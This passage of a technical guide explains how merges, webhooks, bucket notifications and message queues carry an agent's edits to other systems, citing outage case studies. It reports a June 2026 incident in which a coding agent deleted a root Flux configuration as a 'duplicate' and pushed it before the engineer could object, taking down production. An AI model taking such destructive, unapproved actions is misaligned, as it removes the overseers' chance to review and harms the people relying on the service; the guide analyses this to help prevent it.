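The controller then compares the rendered manifests with the cluster. If an Application differs, Argo CD marks it "OutOfSync" and, if automatic sync is off, leaves it for a person to sync. With automatic sync on, Argo CD applies the manifests, but it makes only one attempt for each combination of commit and settings unless someone has configured retries. A merge that fails to apply may therefore leave the old version running until the next commit. Flux, by contrast, repeats a failed attempt at the retry interval, which defaults to the ordinary reconciliation interval, according to Flux's *Kustomization*. A Kustomization can also depend on others and wait until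 they are ready. If two depend on each other, Flux never applies either.

Argo CD and Flux differ more in how they handle pruning. Argo CD's automatic sync deletes nothing unless someone turns pruning on. A Flux Kustomization must set `prune` to either `true` or `false`, and the manual's main example uses `true`. With `true`, Flux removes any object it applied earlier that is missing from the current commit, and deleting the Kustomization removes everything it applied.

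GitOps tools can undo changes made directly in the cluster. Argo CD leaves these changes in place by default, but with self-healing on, it restores the version in git after about five seconds. Flux reverses them each time it reapplies the files from git. An agent that fixes a fault with a direct command may therefore get a success message, confirm that the fault is gone, and then have its repair undone before the conversation ends.

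| Setting | Value | Wait after a change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Argo CD, polling | 120 s plus up to 60 s | At most 3 minutes, on average about 75 seconds |
| Flux, polling as `flux bootstrap` sets it | 1 minute | At most 1 minute, on average 30 seconds |
| Either, with a webhook | None | Usually seconds |
| Argo CD, self-healing | Off; 5 s when on | About 5 seconds |
| Flux, correction of drift | 10 minutes in the manual's example | At most 10 minutes |

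A person who objects to an agent's merge thus has a minute or two at best to revert it. If the revert reaches the branch before the controller's next check, the controller skips the faulty commit, because it reads only the latest version. Flux's Kustomization interval, often set to ten minutes, does not extend this time, because Flux handles a newly fetched commit at once and uses the interval only for repeat checks.

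The repository that an agent edits may contain no sign of this. Argo CD's manual describes a common arrangement in which a pipeline builds a new version of a program and commits the version number to a separate repository of manifests, which is the only one Argo CD watches. An agent working on the program can find this commit step in the pipeline's file, but it needs access to the manifest repository to find out whether sync is automatic.

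### Infrastructure runs and previews of the difference

Teams also use files in git to describe networks, databases and access rights at a cloud provider. Terraform, a widely used tool for this, compares the files with its record of existing resources and produces a plan that lists what it would create, change and destroy. For each pull request, HCP Terraform, the hosted version, makes a plan that nobody can apply, and it starts a new run when the pull request merges. By default, that run waits after planning for a person to confirm it, but a setting called auto-apply skips the wait. The setting is in the HCP Terraform workspace, not the repository, so an agent without an HCP Terraform account can't tell whether its merge will change resources without confirmation. A successful run can also start runs in other workspaces, which may have auto-apply on even if the first does not.

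Atlantis, an open-source server that teams run themselves, usually changes the infrastructure before the merge. It posts the plan as a comment on the pull request, and anyone with permission can then carry it out by commenting `atlantis apply`. Depending on the settings, the pull request may need approval first. This comment can rebuild a database, and the merge itself may change nothing. If someone merges without applying, the next plan for the same directory includes the unapplied change. An agent that made one change but sees three in the plan should find out where the other two came from before it applies the plan.

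Argo CD and Flux have similar previews, `argocd app diff` and `flux diff kustomization`. Such previews are the most direct way for an agent to learn what a merge would do, because they compare the rendered result with the actual cluster. However, an agent needs access to run them, and that access can expose sensitive information. Terraform's record of resources, for example, can contain passwords in plain text.

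A preview also shows only the first step, not the effects that follow. A preview of OpenAI's change would have shown one new service on each cluster, but not the load it would put on the control plane. Terraform's preview leaves out some values, which it marks as known only after the change. A plan can also go out of date if someone else merges first, so the plan to check is the one HCP Terraform makes after the merge, which can be reviewed before it is applied only if auto-apply is off.

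### The June 2026 Flux incident

Only one of the outages described here involved an agent. Blended Labs' *How I took down prod* describes an engineer who spent the morning of 29 June 2026 with a coding agent, investigating why a service kept failing to deploy. The company's cluster ran on Flux with pruning enabled. After an hour of useful fixes, the agent found two configuration blocks, in different files, that had the same name and apparently the same purpose. It said it would remove one as a duplicate and pushed the commit before the engineer could press Escape.

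| Commit | Message, shortened |
| --- | --- |
| 12:12 | Add a source to the `flux-system` configuration |
| 12:15 | Remove duplicate `flux-system` configuration and add a timeout |
| 12:19 | Restore the configuration removed by accident |

The deleted block was the root configuration, which specified where Flux would find production, staging and monitoring, among others. The engineer objected at once, but Flux had already fetched the commit and deleted the object that governed all the others, including Flux's own setup. The engineer's screen showed only one of about a dozen services remaining. The 12:15 commit combined the deletion with a routine timeout change, and its message began with "fix". A reviewer might still have questioned the word "remove", but the agent had pushed directly to the branch that Flux monitored.

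Recovery took three steps: push a revert, apply the restored configuration to the cluster by hand, and wait 90 seconds. The manual step was necessary because Flux no longer had the object that would have made it read the revert. Blended Labs reports roughly 11 minutes from detection to full recovery. Since detection can't have come before 12:15, the system was back at about 12:26 at the earliest, at least seven minutes after the restoring commit. Blended Labs also reports recovery within two minutes of the fix landing, which fits this timeline only if "landing" means the manual step and not the commit.

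The account is unclear about what customers lost. It says production was gone and the cluster had deleted everything, but it also says the services were frozen, "not crashed, not broken", and unreachable by the tools that manage them. Either outcome is possible under Flux's rules. Deleting the root removes the Kustomizations beneath it, and each of those removes its own programs if pruning is on. But if Flux removed its own controllers early, nothing was left to finish the deletions, and the programs may have kept running unmanaged. A recovery in 90 seconds fits a little better with the programs having kept running, though many programs can restart in that time.

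The post ends with a transcript labeled "(not so) real", in which the engineer tells the agent to leave the duplicate for later and the agent deletes it anyway. The main account contains no such instruction. In that version, the agent announced what it was about to do and did it too quickly for anyone to object, which is a different failure and needs a different remedy. People make the same mistake, and the engineer admits to having made it before. In the community chat of Ory, a company that makes login software, a staff member gave a similar explanation for an outage. A CI automation had apparently removed three files that coordinated the company's clusters, and the system then treated every program as due for removal. Another participant replied that they had recently done the same thing with Flux.

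### Position in the repository and size of the change

On 24 August 2021, the travel site Skyscanner lost 478 services after an edit that its engineers thought would have no effect. iximiuz Labs' *Incident replay*, a training exercise based on Skyscanner's post about the outage, explains that the edit removed the template delimiters `{{` and `}}` from a root configuration file that supplied every region. The template no longer produced usable configuration, and the change reached every region at once. Argo CD compared the running services with configuration that now described none, and deleted them in every region. The website and apps were down for four and a half hours, and full recovery took two more days. Skyscanner had divided its system into cells to keep a fault in one region from spreading, but all the cells took their configuration from the same file.

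iximiuz Labs concludes that blast radius is "a property of position, not of diff size". The way pruning works supports this. If *A* is the set of objects that the controller applied last time and *N* is the set that the new commit renders, pruning deletes

D = A \ N

that is, everything in *A* that is missing from *N*. The number of edited lines doesn't appear in the formula. A thousand new lines of documentation leave *D* empty, while two lost delimiters can make it equal to *A*. And if *D* contains an Application or a Kustomization, the objects which that one manages may follow, so a deletion near the root can spread further than the list of deleted objects suggests.

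InfluxData's *Deleting Production in a Few Easy Steps (and How to Fix It)* describes how the company, which sells a hosted database, accidentally deleted a production environment. An engineer opened a pull request to add a second application to one cluster, but an error in the company's automation gave the new objects the name of an existing application, `app01` instead of `app02`. Reviewers examined both the source and the rendered manifests, as they always did, and missed the one-digit difference. Argo CD applied the objects in file order, so the later `app01` replaced the earlier one, which was the company's core product. Because the pull request only added lines, a rule requiring extra checks for deletions or edits to root files would not have caught the error, but a search for duplicate names would have.

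CERN, the European physics laboratory, had an outage that neither the size nor the position of the change explains. *When One Line Took Thousands of Websites Offline* (Barros and Henschel, 2023) describes a one-line commit that disabled a particular version of Drupal, the software behind many of the laboratory's websites. Someone had just introduced a bug into the deployment tool. The bug caused a cluster component with the power to delete projects to connect to the staging environment. Any commit that ran the tool that afternoon would probably have had the same result. Barros and Henschel still advise engineers never to underestimate small changes, but the evidence better supports their other lesson, that teams should check the output as well as review the input. A preview might have shown the wrong address for the component, but not the deletions that followed.

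Published incidents are also a biased sample. Engineers write up a tiny edit that took down a large site because the contrast is striking, but nobody writes up the root-file edits that did no harm. For example, *Tale of 'metadpata'* (Ocytko and Roccia, 2024) reports that a single character brought down the online shop Zalando in November 2022. Such cases show that an edit's size is a poor guide to its danger, but they don't show how often edits near the root go wrong. An edit's position near the root is a good reason for an agent to stop and run a preview, which is better evidence of danger than size or position.

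Labels, rather than files, sometimes determine where an application is deployed. Adevinta, which runs classified-advertising sites, uses labels on its GitHub repositories and clusters to choose which repositories Argo CD installs on each cluster. An agent asked to tidy up repository labels could take an application out of production without making a commit.

### What a revert brings back

Supporters of GitOps can fairly cite the 11-minute recovery. The repository's history records every change, so the engineer could immediately find the faulty commit and see exactly what state to restore. Blended Labs' estimate that recovery would otherwise have taken hours is plausible but only a guess. The other incidents are less encouraging for GitOps.

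| Incident | Did a revert restore service? | Time to full recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blended Labs | Yes, once the engineer had also applied it by hand | About 11 minutes from detection |
| OpenAI | No, because engineers couldn't reach the control plane to remove the change | 5 hours 15 minutes from merge |
| InfluxData | No, engineers abandoned it | Just under 6 hours from merge |
| CERN | No, the deletions had already happened | About 25 hours from push |
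| Skyscanner | Only in part, or slowly | 4.5 hours down, then two more days |

InfluxData's engineers began a revert but stopped almost at once, because Argo CD would have created a new, empty copy of the database service, without the customers' data or the records of their users and dashboards. The storage had survived because the company had configured Kubernetes to retain it, so the team recreated the missing objects by hand, reattached the storage and restored the rest from backups, without losing any data. CERN's engineers reset the cluster to its last working configuration 39 minutes after the push, but the projects were already gone. The main website, home.cern, came back at nine that evening and the rest the next afternoon.

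Reverting a merge restores only the description of what should be running. That is enough for a program that keeps nothing between requests, because Kubernetes can start it again from scratch, but it is not enough for a database, and restoring the description too early can make matters worse. Skyscanner's case falls somewhere in between. According to Class Central's listing of a talk by Skyscanner engineers, *How a couple of characters and GitOps brought down our site*, GitOps first made the outage worse and then sped up the recovery.

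Whether to enable pruning is a separate decision from whether to enable automatic sync. Without pruning, a removed program keeps running and costing money, and a permission that someone deletes from the repository stays in force, which may be worse than an outage. But pruning is also why the missing lines led to deleted services at Blended Labs and Skyscanner. Automatic sync with pruning is reasonable for programs that store nothing. For storage, and for the root objects that manage everything else, it saves little time compared with the hours that can be lost to a mistaken deletion.

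### Guards against mistaken merges

Unless `allowEmpty` is set, Argo CD will not prune an Application that renders no objects. This catches an error like Skyscanner's when the template renders nothing, but not when it still renders one object out of 478. The iximiuz Labs exercise adds a stricter check, which counts the rendered services and stops if there are fewer than the configuration lists. The exercise tests that the check blocks incomplete output and allows complete output, since a check that refused every change would stop all deployments.

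Operators can also protect individual objects. Argo CD's *Sync Options* describes an annotation, `Prune=false`, that exempts an object from pruning, and Flux has an equivalent label. InfluxData put the annotation on everything that stores data and on the namespaces (named sections of a cluster) that contain it, because deleting a namespace deletes its contents. The annotation is on the running object, so a commit that only deletes the object's file leaves the protection in place. In Flux, setting the deletion policy of a root Kustomization to `Orphan` keeps the objects beneath it in place if someone deletes the root. With that setting, the June incident would probably have left the objects running but unmanaged.

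InfluxData also turned on `FailOnSharedResource`, which makes a sync fail if another Application already manages one of the objects. It began storing each object in its own file, so a repeated name now appears in a pull request as an overwrite rather than an addition. Argo CD's `Prune=confirm` holds a deletion until someone confirms it through the interface, by running a command or by annotating the Application. An agent with permission to annotate the Application could confirm its own deletion, so the agent's account should lack that permission.

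Staged rollout limits the damage from faults that no preview shows. The engineer behind ahmet.im, commenting on OpenAI's outage, called its rollout window very tight and described deploying to production one region at a time, waiting 30 to 60 minutes after each. OpenAI's stored addresses would have expired within 30 minutes, so the fault would have appeared while most clusters were still untouched. Even a long test on a staging cluster of ordinary size would not have revealed it, because only large clusters failed. Staged rollout also delays changes. With six regions, the five waits between them add two and a half to five hours, and an urgent security fix has to wait as well or bypass the rule. A repository can support staged rollout with a directory for each region, so that an agent's commit changes one region first.

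Argo CD can also restrict syncs to certain hours. According to Argo CD's *Sync Windows*, if an "allow" window covers an Application, syncs run only while such a window is open, and an active "deny" window overrides any "allow". An administrator can exempt manual syncs. If agents work through the night, a window limited to office hours at least ensures that somebody is awake when their merges take effect. But the merges accumulate until the window opens, and Argo CD then applies all of the night's changes at once by syncing to the latest commit.

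Suspending a controller before an agent starts a risky task gives more time than trying to outrun the next check. While a Flux Kustomization is suspended, Flux neither applies new commits nor corrects drift. In Argo CD, an administrator can turn off automatic sync, but for Applications that an ApplicationSet generates, changing the setting on the Application itself has no effect, which is an unpleasant thing to learn in an emergency. (Holding a change until a named person approves it is a separate matter, which comes later.)

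Unpausing a pipeline also starts any runs waiting in its queue. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2024-09-20* (2024) records that staff unpaused an infrastructure pipeline for a live cluster at 11:21. By 11:22 a run left in the queue from a pull request had destroyed the links between the cluster's subnets and their routing tables, and services went offline. The team repaired the network at 11:33.

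## Webhooks and storage notifications: finding out who will be told

CI workflows and GitOps controllers usually run on systems that the agent's own organisation can inspect and stop. But a webhook may report the same commit to a server that belongs to a supplier, a reseller or the maker of an app that someone installed years ago. The organisation can't control what that server does next, so the agent should find out about the webhook before making the change. How much it can find out depends on the platform. Some return a list of subscriptions that looks complete but contains only the agent's own.

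### One delivery, step by step

The payment company Stripe documents the whole process for developers whose software reacts to payments:

1. A developer registers the public web address of a server. Stripe allows up to 16 destinations and creates a secret key for each webhook address.
2. The developer selects event types, such as a successful payment, and a format. A *snapshot* event contains a copy of the record as it was when the event occurred. A *thin* event contains little more than an ID, and the receiver fetches the current record itself.
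3. When a matching event occurs, Stripe sends an HTTP request to the address with the event's data and a signature.
4. The server checks the signature, returns a success code straight away and only then starts its own work, such as marking an invoice as paid.
5. If no success code arrives, Stripe tries again at growing intervals for up to three days.

Stripe computes the signature from the secret, the time of sending *t* and the body of the request:

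signature = HMAC-SHA256(secret, *t* + "." + body)

The sender signs each message using HMAC-SHA256, a standard function whose result nobody can feasibly reproduce without the secret that the sender and the receiving server share. The server repeats the calculation and compares the results. By default, Stripe's libraries also reject messages more than five minutes old, so an attacker can't record one and send it again the next day. GitHub's *Validating webhook deliveries* describes a similar check without the timestamp. A valid signature proves where a message came from, but a message triggered by an agent's mistaken edit also has a valid signature.

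A server may receive the same event twice. If it processes the event before responding and takes too long, Stripe counts the delivery as failed and sends it again. Stripe advises developers to record the ID of each event and ignore repeats. GitHub's repeated deliveries also keep their original identifier, according to GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks*. A receiver that doesn't check for repeats may ship the same order twice. Events can also arrive out of order, so a notification that an invoice was paid may arrive before the one that it was created.

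Services differ in how they retry failed webhook deliveries. Shopify, which hosts online shops, retries eight times over four hours. GitHub does not retry automatically, but its *Redelivering webhooks* explains how an administrator can resend a recent delivery by hand. Stripe keeps retrying long enough that notice of a change an agent makes on Friday evening can reach a broken server when someone repairs it on Monday morning.

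For a few event types, Stripe waits for the receiver's answer before it continues. For example, a company that issues payment cards can use such a webhook to approve or refuse each purchase. These webhooks affect the original action as well as what follows it.

### Why nobody can recall a delivered event

A webhook sends a message about an event to another server. Correcting the record at the source creates a second event but leaves the first message on the receiver's server. Stripe's event objects, for example, can't change after creation, so if someone updates a charge, the original event still contains the old values. By the time an agent notices its mistake, the receiver may have shipped goods or emailed customers.

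Retries can undo a quick correction. According to Shopify's *Updates to webhook retry mechanism*, a retried message carries the data from the time of the event. Suppose someone enters 93 euros for the kettle and corrects it to 39 a minute later. The reseller's server is failing intermittently, so the first message fails, the correction gets through at once, and an hour later a retry delivers 93. Shopify includes a timestamp so that receivers can discard stale messages, but if the reseller's software ignores it, the wrong price replaces the right one.

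Mistakes are easier to correct with thin events, because the receiver fetches the current record when the message arrives, so a correction made before then prevents the harm. On Stripe, someone with access to the settings can also stop undelivered messages by disabling the destination, since Stripe stops retrying an event if its destination is disabled when the next retry is due. While the destination is disabled, the receiver also misses every other event, including those for genuine payments.

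### GitHub's separate lists

An agent that wants to know which outside services will learn of a push has to make at least three requests. With GitHub's command-line tool, they are:

```
gh api --paginate repos/OWNER/REPO/hooks
gh api --paginate orgs/ORG/hooks
gh api --paginate orgs/ORG/installations
```

| List | What it covers | Who can read it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repository webhooks | Events in one repository | Repository administrators |
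| Organisation webhooks | Events in every repository the organisation owns, and events such as a new member joining | Organisation owners and people with a special permission |
| Installed GitHub Apps | Events that each app has chosen, in all repositories or a selection | Organisation owners |

GitHub's *REST API endpoints for repository webhooks* lists a read-only permission for webhooks, so an administrator can issue a token that lets an agent view webhooks but not edit them. The API returns each webhook's receiving address, event types and active status. An agent that searches the event types for `push` should also search for `*`, which subscribes an address to every event type.

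The organisation's webhooks are easy to forget because the repository's list doesn't include them. According to GitHub's *REST API endpoints for organization webhooks*, users can't list webhooks that OAuth apps (integrations that act with a user's authority) created, and an OAuth app can list only those it created. Even an owner's list may therefore be incomplete without any sign of it.

GitHub (2019) introduced the request that lists an organisation's installed apps. Each app has a single webhook, with its address stored in the app's own settings, so the organisation can see that an app receives pushes but not where they go. If the list gives an app's access only as "selected" repositories, the owner has to open the app's settings to find out whether the agent's repository is one of them.

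According to GitHub's *Types of webhooks*, companies on GitHub Enterprise can also have webhooks that cover all their organisations, and enterprise owners manage these through the website. GitHub allows 20 webhooks per event type at each level (repository, organisation and enterprise), so one push could reach 60 addresses, not counting apps.

If an account lacks permission to list webhooks, GitHub may respond with "Resource not found", which an agent could easily take to mean that there are none. When no webhooks exist, GitHub returns an empty list and a success code. Each repository webhook's entry includes a `test_url`. A POST request to that address sends the latest push to the subscriber again, so an agent that tries it to be thorough may start a second deployment.

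### Shopify and Microsoft Graph return the caller's own subscriptions

Shopify's `webhookSubscriptions` query returns only the webhooks of the app that makes the request, although the manual suggests using it to audit active webhooks. If an agent works through its own app and that app has no webhooks, the agent will get an empty list, even if ten other apps will react when it changes a price. The query can filter by topic, address and date, but it has no option to include other apps.

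The query omits even the app's own subscriptions if the developer set them up in the app's configuration file, which Shopify recommends as the easier method. A shop's staff can also add webhooks in the shop's notification settings, and a reply in the Shopify developer forum thread *Webhooks retry after an error* treats these as separate from app webhooks. Shopify's *Troubleshoot Events* covers another delivery system, Events, which has its own subscriptions.

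Microsoft Graph is the interface through which programs read and change mail, calendars, files and other data in Microsoft 365. Its list of subscriptions also starts with the caller's own, but Microsoft offers wider views to some callers:

| How the agent's app calls Graph | Subscriptions in the response |
| --- | --- |
| For a signed-in user, with ordinary permissions | Those this app created for that user |
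| On its own behalf, with no user signed in | Those this app created for itself or any user |
| For an ordinary user, with `Subscription.Read.All` | Those any app created for that user |
| For a Global Administrator, with `Subscription.Read.All` | Those any app created for any user |

The wider permission is available only when a user is signed in, so an agent that runs unattended under its own identity can't get the full list, whatever an administrator grants it. Only an app acting for a signed-in Global Administrator receives it, so the practical option is for an administrator to run the request and give the agent the result. That result will go out of date, because subscriptions expire unless their apps renew them.

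An empty first page of results doesn't mean there are no subscriptions. Prioste (2022), in *Graph Api Subscription List Empty*, reported that the list of subscriptions always came back empty, although requesting a particular subscription by its ID worked. Another user replied that around 30 empty pages can come before the first result. An agent should keep following the link to the next page until there isn't one.

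Matching the results to a planned edit also takes care. A program subscribes to changes in a whole SharePoint list, so a search for the address of one item finds nothing. Microsoft notes that creating or soft-deleting a group triggers the `updated` type. An agent that checks only for `deleted` subscriptions before deleting a group will therefore miss programs subscribed to `updated`, which will also be notified.

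### One CSV file in a shared bucket

Cloud providers store files in containers called buckets, and a bucket can send a notification when someone adds, replaces or deletes a file. A new file may start a virus scan, an import into a database or an email to whoever was waiting for it. An agent can therefore set off other actions by uploading a new file, even though the upload may look safe because it leaves existing files alone.

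Suppose a buyer at the online shop asks an agent to put a draft of the spring prices where the buyer can open it. The agent plans to upload `incoming/spring-draft.csv` to a bucket called `shop-files` on Amazon S3, the storage service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). It first reads the bucket's notification settings:

```
aws s3api get-bucket-notification-configuration --bucket shop-files
```

```json
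{
  "TopicConfigurations": [{
    "TopicArn": "arn:aws:sns:eu-west-1:111122223333:new-files",
    "Events": ["s3:ObjectCreated:*"],
    "Filter": {"Key": {"FilterRules": [
      {"Name": "prefix", "Value": "incoming/"},
      {"Name": "suffix", "Value": ".csv"}]}}
  }],
  "LambdaFunctionConfigurations": [{
    "LambdaFunctionArn":
      "arn:aws:lambda:eu-west-1:111122223333:function:make-thumbnail",
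    "Events": ["s3:ObjectCreated:*"],
    "Filter": {"Key": {"FilterRules": [
      {"Name": "suffix", "Value": ".jpg"}]}}
  }],
  "EventBridgeConfiguration": {}
}
```

| Setting | Does the draft match? | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `new-files`, a topic | Yes, by folder and file ending | Every subscriber to the topic gets a message |
| `make-thumbnail`, a function | No, it handles only `.jpg` files | Nothing |
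| EventBridge, an event bus | Yes, it has no filter here | Any rule on the bus that matches the event runs |

The empty braces after `EventBridgeConfiguration` mean that S3 sends the bucket's events to EventBridge. If the feature were off, the line would be absent.

The settings show the topic but not its subscribers, and listing those takes a separate request and a separate permission. Here the topic has two subscribers, the reseller's server and a function that loads each new price file into the product database. Uploading the draft would put the spring prices into effect, and the price changes would then trigger the wish-list emails. The agent can avoid notifying the topic by uploading the file to `drafts/` instead, but it still has to check the EventBridge rules or ask someone who can.

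Deleting the file after the upload probably wouldn't help, because import functions like this one usually start within seconds, and the prices would already be in the database. S3's notification contains the file's name and size but not its contents, so deleting the file would make the import fail only if the function hadn't opened it yet.

Topics are common in these settings because S3 rejects settings that would send the same event for the same file to two direct targets. A team that wants several programs to react has to put a topic or an event bus in between, so the bucket's settings may show a single recipient when there are a dozen.

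According to AWS's *GetBucketNotificationConfiguration*, only a bucket's owner can read its notification settings by default, but the owner can grant others permission. The request doesn't work for directory buckets, which are built for speed. It returns an empty result if the bucket has no notifications and an error if the account lacks permission, so an agent on S3 can tell these cases apart.

Google Cloud Storage sends its bucket notifications to topics in Pub/Sub, Google's messaging service. This command lists them for an account with the `storage.buckets.get` permission:

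```
gcloud storage buckets notifications list gs://shop-files
```

The event for a new or replaced file is `OBJECT_FINALIZE`, and a configuration that names no event types sends notifications for all of them. Google's filters can match the start of a file's name but not its ending. If the shop used Google, the topic would receive a notification for every file added to `incoming/`, and the import function would have to check for `.csv` itself. An agent couldn't tell from the notification settings whether the function makes that check. Programs can also react to Google's audit logs, which record uploads if an administrator has turned on that logging. These programs don't appear in the bucket's list of notification configurations.

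### Recipients that no list includes

A list of webhook subscriptions doesn't include programs that only poll for changes. Many apps use both webhooks and polling. Shopify describes it as common practice to build a job that periodically fetches whatever the webhooks may have missed, so disabling such an app's webhook only delays the update until the job next runs. Stripe's *Manage webhook endpoints* explains how to list past events through the API, which a program with the right key can do without registering an address.

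A listed recipient may also pass the event on. Stripe and Shopify can both deliver events to Amazon's EventBridge, and Microsoft Graph can deliver them to Azure's Event Hubs and Event Grid, where any number of programs may receive them. An ordinary web address can also lead to many recipients if it belongs to an automation service that forwards each message to a chat channel, a spreadsheet and a mailing list. A storage bucket may copy new files to a second bucket that has its own notifications.

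An agent may not be able to see some subscriptions because they belong to a different level of the organisation. On Stripe, an organisation can register a destination for events from all its accounts, and a platform such as a marketplace can register one for events from its connected sellers' accounts. An agent with access to one seller's account shouldn't expect to find the marketplace's webhook there.

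An agent can cover some of these gaps by asking who could read the record. An app generally needs permission to read a shop's products whether it subscribes to them or polls for them, so a list of installed apps with that permission includes both kinds. It also includes apps that will do nothing, but an employee can usually pick out the ones that matter in a few minutes. This approach still misses anyone who receives the data from those apps or reads a public page.

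### What delivery logs add

A delivery log shows who received an event, not just who was subscribed to it. According to GitHub's *Viewing webhook deliveries*, the log contains each request GitHub sent, the time and the server's response. If a colleague made a similar change yesterday, an agent with access can look up which addresses were notified and what data they received. This is a good check on the agent's reading of the settings because it doesn't depend on interpreting event types correctly.

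GitHub's log of webhook deliveries covers only the past three days, so a webhook that fires once a month will usually have no entries. Administrators can view the log for their repository's webhooks, but only an app's owner and managers can view the app's deliveries. An organisation that installs an app therefore can't use its own logs to see what GitHub has sent to that app.

A success code in the log shows only that the server received the message. Because Stripe and other services ask receivers to answer before doing any work, the same code appears whether the receiver later shipped an order, crashed or ignored the event. Stripe's log also marks deliveries as pending and gives the time of the next attempt, so an agent can see how long it has to correct a mistake before Stripe sends the message again.

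Logs are most useful after an error. They preserve the exact data sent to each address, so an employee can write to a reseller to say what wrong price it received, when it arrived and what the correct price is. A list of current subscribers may be less help, because Shopify deletes a subscription made through its API after eight consecutive failed deliveries. A partner that received the wrong price in the morning could be gone from the list by the evening.

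### Renaming, moving and deleting

Renaming a GitHub repository doesn't remove its webhooks, and subscribers can receive the rename itself as an event. But the receiving software may stop working. If the reseller's server looks for messages from `shop-prices` and the repository is now called `catalogue`, the server may accept every delivery and ignore it, while GitHub's log shows only success codes.

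Transferring a repository to another organisation changes who is notified of its events. The repository's own webhooks move with it, but the new organisation's webhooks now cover it instead of the old organisation's. Apps with access to all of the new organisation's repositories also gain access to it. An agent that prepares a transfer should therefore check the webhook and app lists of both organisations. Deleting a repository removes its webhooks, but the organisation's webhooks can still send a notification of the deletion.

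In storage buckets, the filters depend on file names, so renaming a file can start an automation or exclude the file from one. S3's general-purpose buckets have no rename operation, so tools copy the file to the new name and delete the old one, which creates two events. If an agent moves 200 old price files from `archive/` to `incoming/`, the shop's import function will load each one as new. The shop will end up with the prices from whichever file finishes loading last, which may not be the most recent.

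Deleting a bucket also deletes its notification settings. If an agent deletes a bucket and recreates it under the same name, perhaps to clear out a failed upload, the new bucket looks the same but sends no notifications. The topic and its subscribers still exist and report no errors, so the shop may not notice until a supplier asks why last week's prices never appeared.

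## Message queues, topics and event buses with unknown consumers

In the storage example, the draft price file would have gone to a topic with two subscribers, and an agent with the right permission could have listed both. Other messaging systems keep less complete lists of subscribers, and some keep none, so a program can read a company's messages for years without anyone registering it.

### One consumer, every subscriber or a matching rule

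Suppose the online shop's order system sends a message for each new order. Who receives it depends on the kind of channel.

| Channel | Who receives the message | What happens when a second program joins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queue, such as Amazon SQS | One consumer, which deletes the message when it has finished | The two programs share the messages, so each gets only some of them |
| Topic, such as Amazon SNS or Google Pub/Sub | Every subscriber, each with its own copy | The first program still gets everything |
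| Event bus, such as Amazon EventBridge | The targets of every rule whose pattern matches the message's content | The first program still gets everything that its rule matches |

Consumers of a queue share its messages, so a new consumer can easily take messages meant for another. If a developer starts a test program with the production queue's address, it may take half the orders from the warehouse's program, and those orders won't ship. An agent can also disrupt delivery just by inspecting messages. When it reads a message from SQS, the service hides that message from other consumers for 30 seconds by default. Many queues also move a message to a separate queue for failures after a set number of reads, so an agent that reads a valid order too many times can cause it to be moved there.

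Kafka, a widely used open-source messaging system, can work as either a queue or a topic. It stores messages in topics, divides each topic into partitions, and gives each message a number, called an offset, within its partition. Apache Kafka's *Class KafkaConsumer&lt;K,V&gt;* explains that consumers can form groups, and that every group subscribed to a topic receives every message, but only one process in the group handles it. One group with ten processes therefore works like a queue, while ten groups with one process each work like ten subscribers. Share groups, which let consumers read in a more queue-like way, became ready for production in version 4.2 (Apache Kafka, 2026).

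Reading a Kafka message doesn't delete it. A program installed on Friday can read Monday's orders if Kafka still holds them, so even a complete list of consumers at the time of sending may leave out later readers.

### What an agent can learn from the sending side

Kafka confirms a message by returning its partition and offset. SNS returns a message ID, and EventBridge returns an event ID even if no rule matches. None of these responses contains the number of recipients or their names.

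An agent may also cause messages without sending any. In *change data capture*, a program reads a database's internal log and publishes a message for each row that someone adds, edits or deletes. If an agent corrects a customer's phone number, the database reports one changed row, and the message goes out separately. The table's definition may contain no sign of this. On PostgreSQL, a common database, the agent can look for programs that read the log with one query:

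```sql
SELECT slot_name, plugin, active FROM pg_replication_slots;
```

A result can show that a program is capturing changes, but not which consumers read the messages it publishes. The agent has to query the messaging system to find that out.

### Kafka groups and the readers outside them

Two commands cover most of what Kafka can report:

```
kafka-groups.sh --bootstrap-server host:9092 --list
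kafka-consumer-groups.sh --bootstrap-server host:9092 \
  --describe --all-groups
```

The first lists groups of every type. The second prints each consumer group's topics, its position in each partition and the address of each connected member. The agent can search this output for the topic it plans to write to. In an example from Confluent, a company that sells Kafka software, a group's committed offset in one partition is 258,420 and the partition ends at 258,519, so the group is 99 messages behind. If an agent's mistaken message is at offset 258,500, there may still be time to ask someone to stop that consumer before it processes the message.

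The commands can miss readers for several reasons:

- **The reader has no group.** A consumer can choose its own partitions and keep its offsets outside Kafka. Apache Kafka gives the example of a search index that stores each offset with the data it has indexed. Such a reader need not appear in any group.
- **The group has expired.** According to Confluent's *View Consumer Group Info in Kafka*, Kafka can delete a group automatically when its last committed offset expires. The default is seven days after the last member leaves, so a job that runs monthly is missing from the list for most of the month.
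- **The group is of another type.** Programs built with Kafka Streams, a library for processing messages, may use a separate type of group. Apache Kafka's *Kafka Streams Groups Tool* describes the command for these, and share groups have another.
- **The account can't view the group.** Kafka leaves out groups that the account has no permission to describe, and it returns no error.

The list can also include groups that don't read messages for a business purpose. For example, worker processes in Kafka Connect, which moves data between Kafka and other systems, use groups to coordinate with one another, according to an Apache Kafka proposal to make group types easier to tell apart.

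Test messages sent to a new topic can still reach existing consumers. Consumers can subscribe to a pattern of topic names, and Confluent warns that a broad pattern can match topics that other applications create. If a consumer group subscribes to every topic that begins with `payments-`, and an agent creates `payments-test` and sends invented payments to it, the group will start processing them. Nobody has to approve the subscription, because Kafka creates a group when its first member connects.

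### Subscriptions that belong to another account

The `list-subscriptions-by-topic` command returns the owner, delivery method and address of each subscription to an SNS topic. According to AWS's *ListSubscriptionsByTopic*, each call returns at most 100 subscriptions, so a longer list takes several calls.

A topic and a subscription to it may have different owners. AWS re:Post's *How do I resolve an “authorization error”* describes a team that subscribes its own SQS queue to a topic in another account. The team's account owns the subscription. The topic's owner can see the subscription in the list but gets an authorisation error when opening its settings. Those settings include any filter on the messages, so an agent on the topic's side can't determine whether the queue will receive a particular message and should assume that it will.

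The same page suggests that a topic's owner who wants control of a subscription can delete it and create it again from the topic's account. An agent that only needs to read the filter should not try this, because the other team would receive nothing until the new subscription was in place, and the new subscription would have no filter unless someone added it.

The SNS subscription list includes the queue but not the programs that read from it, and SQS keeps no register of those programs. An administrator can list the Amazon-hosted functions that AWS has connected to the queue, but a program on an ordinary server only needs a valid credential to request messages and doesn't appear in that list. SQS publishes a count of messages received, which can show that the queue is being read but doesn't identify the reader.

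Google Pub/Sub offers two lists, and neither is enough alone:

```
gcloud pubsub topics list-subscriptions TOPIC_ID
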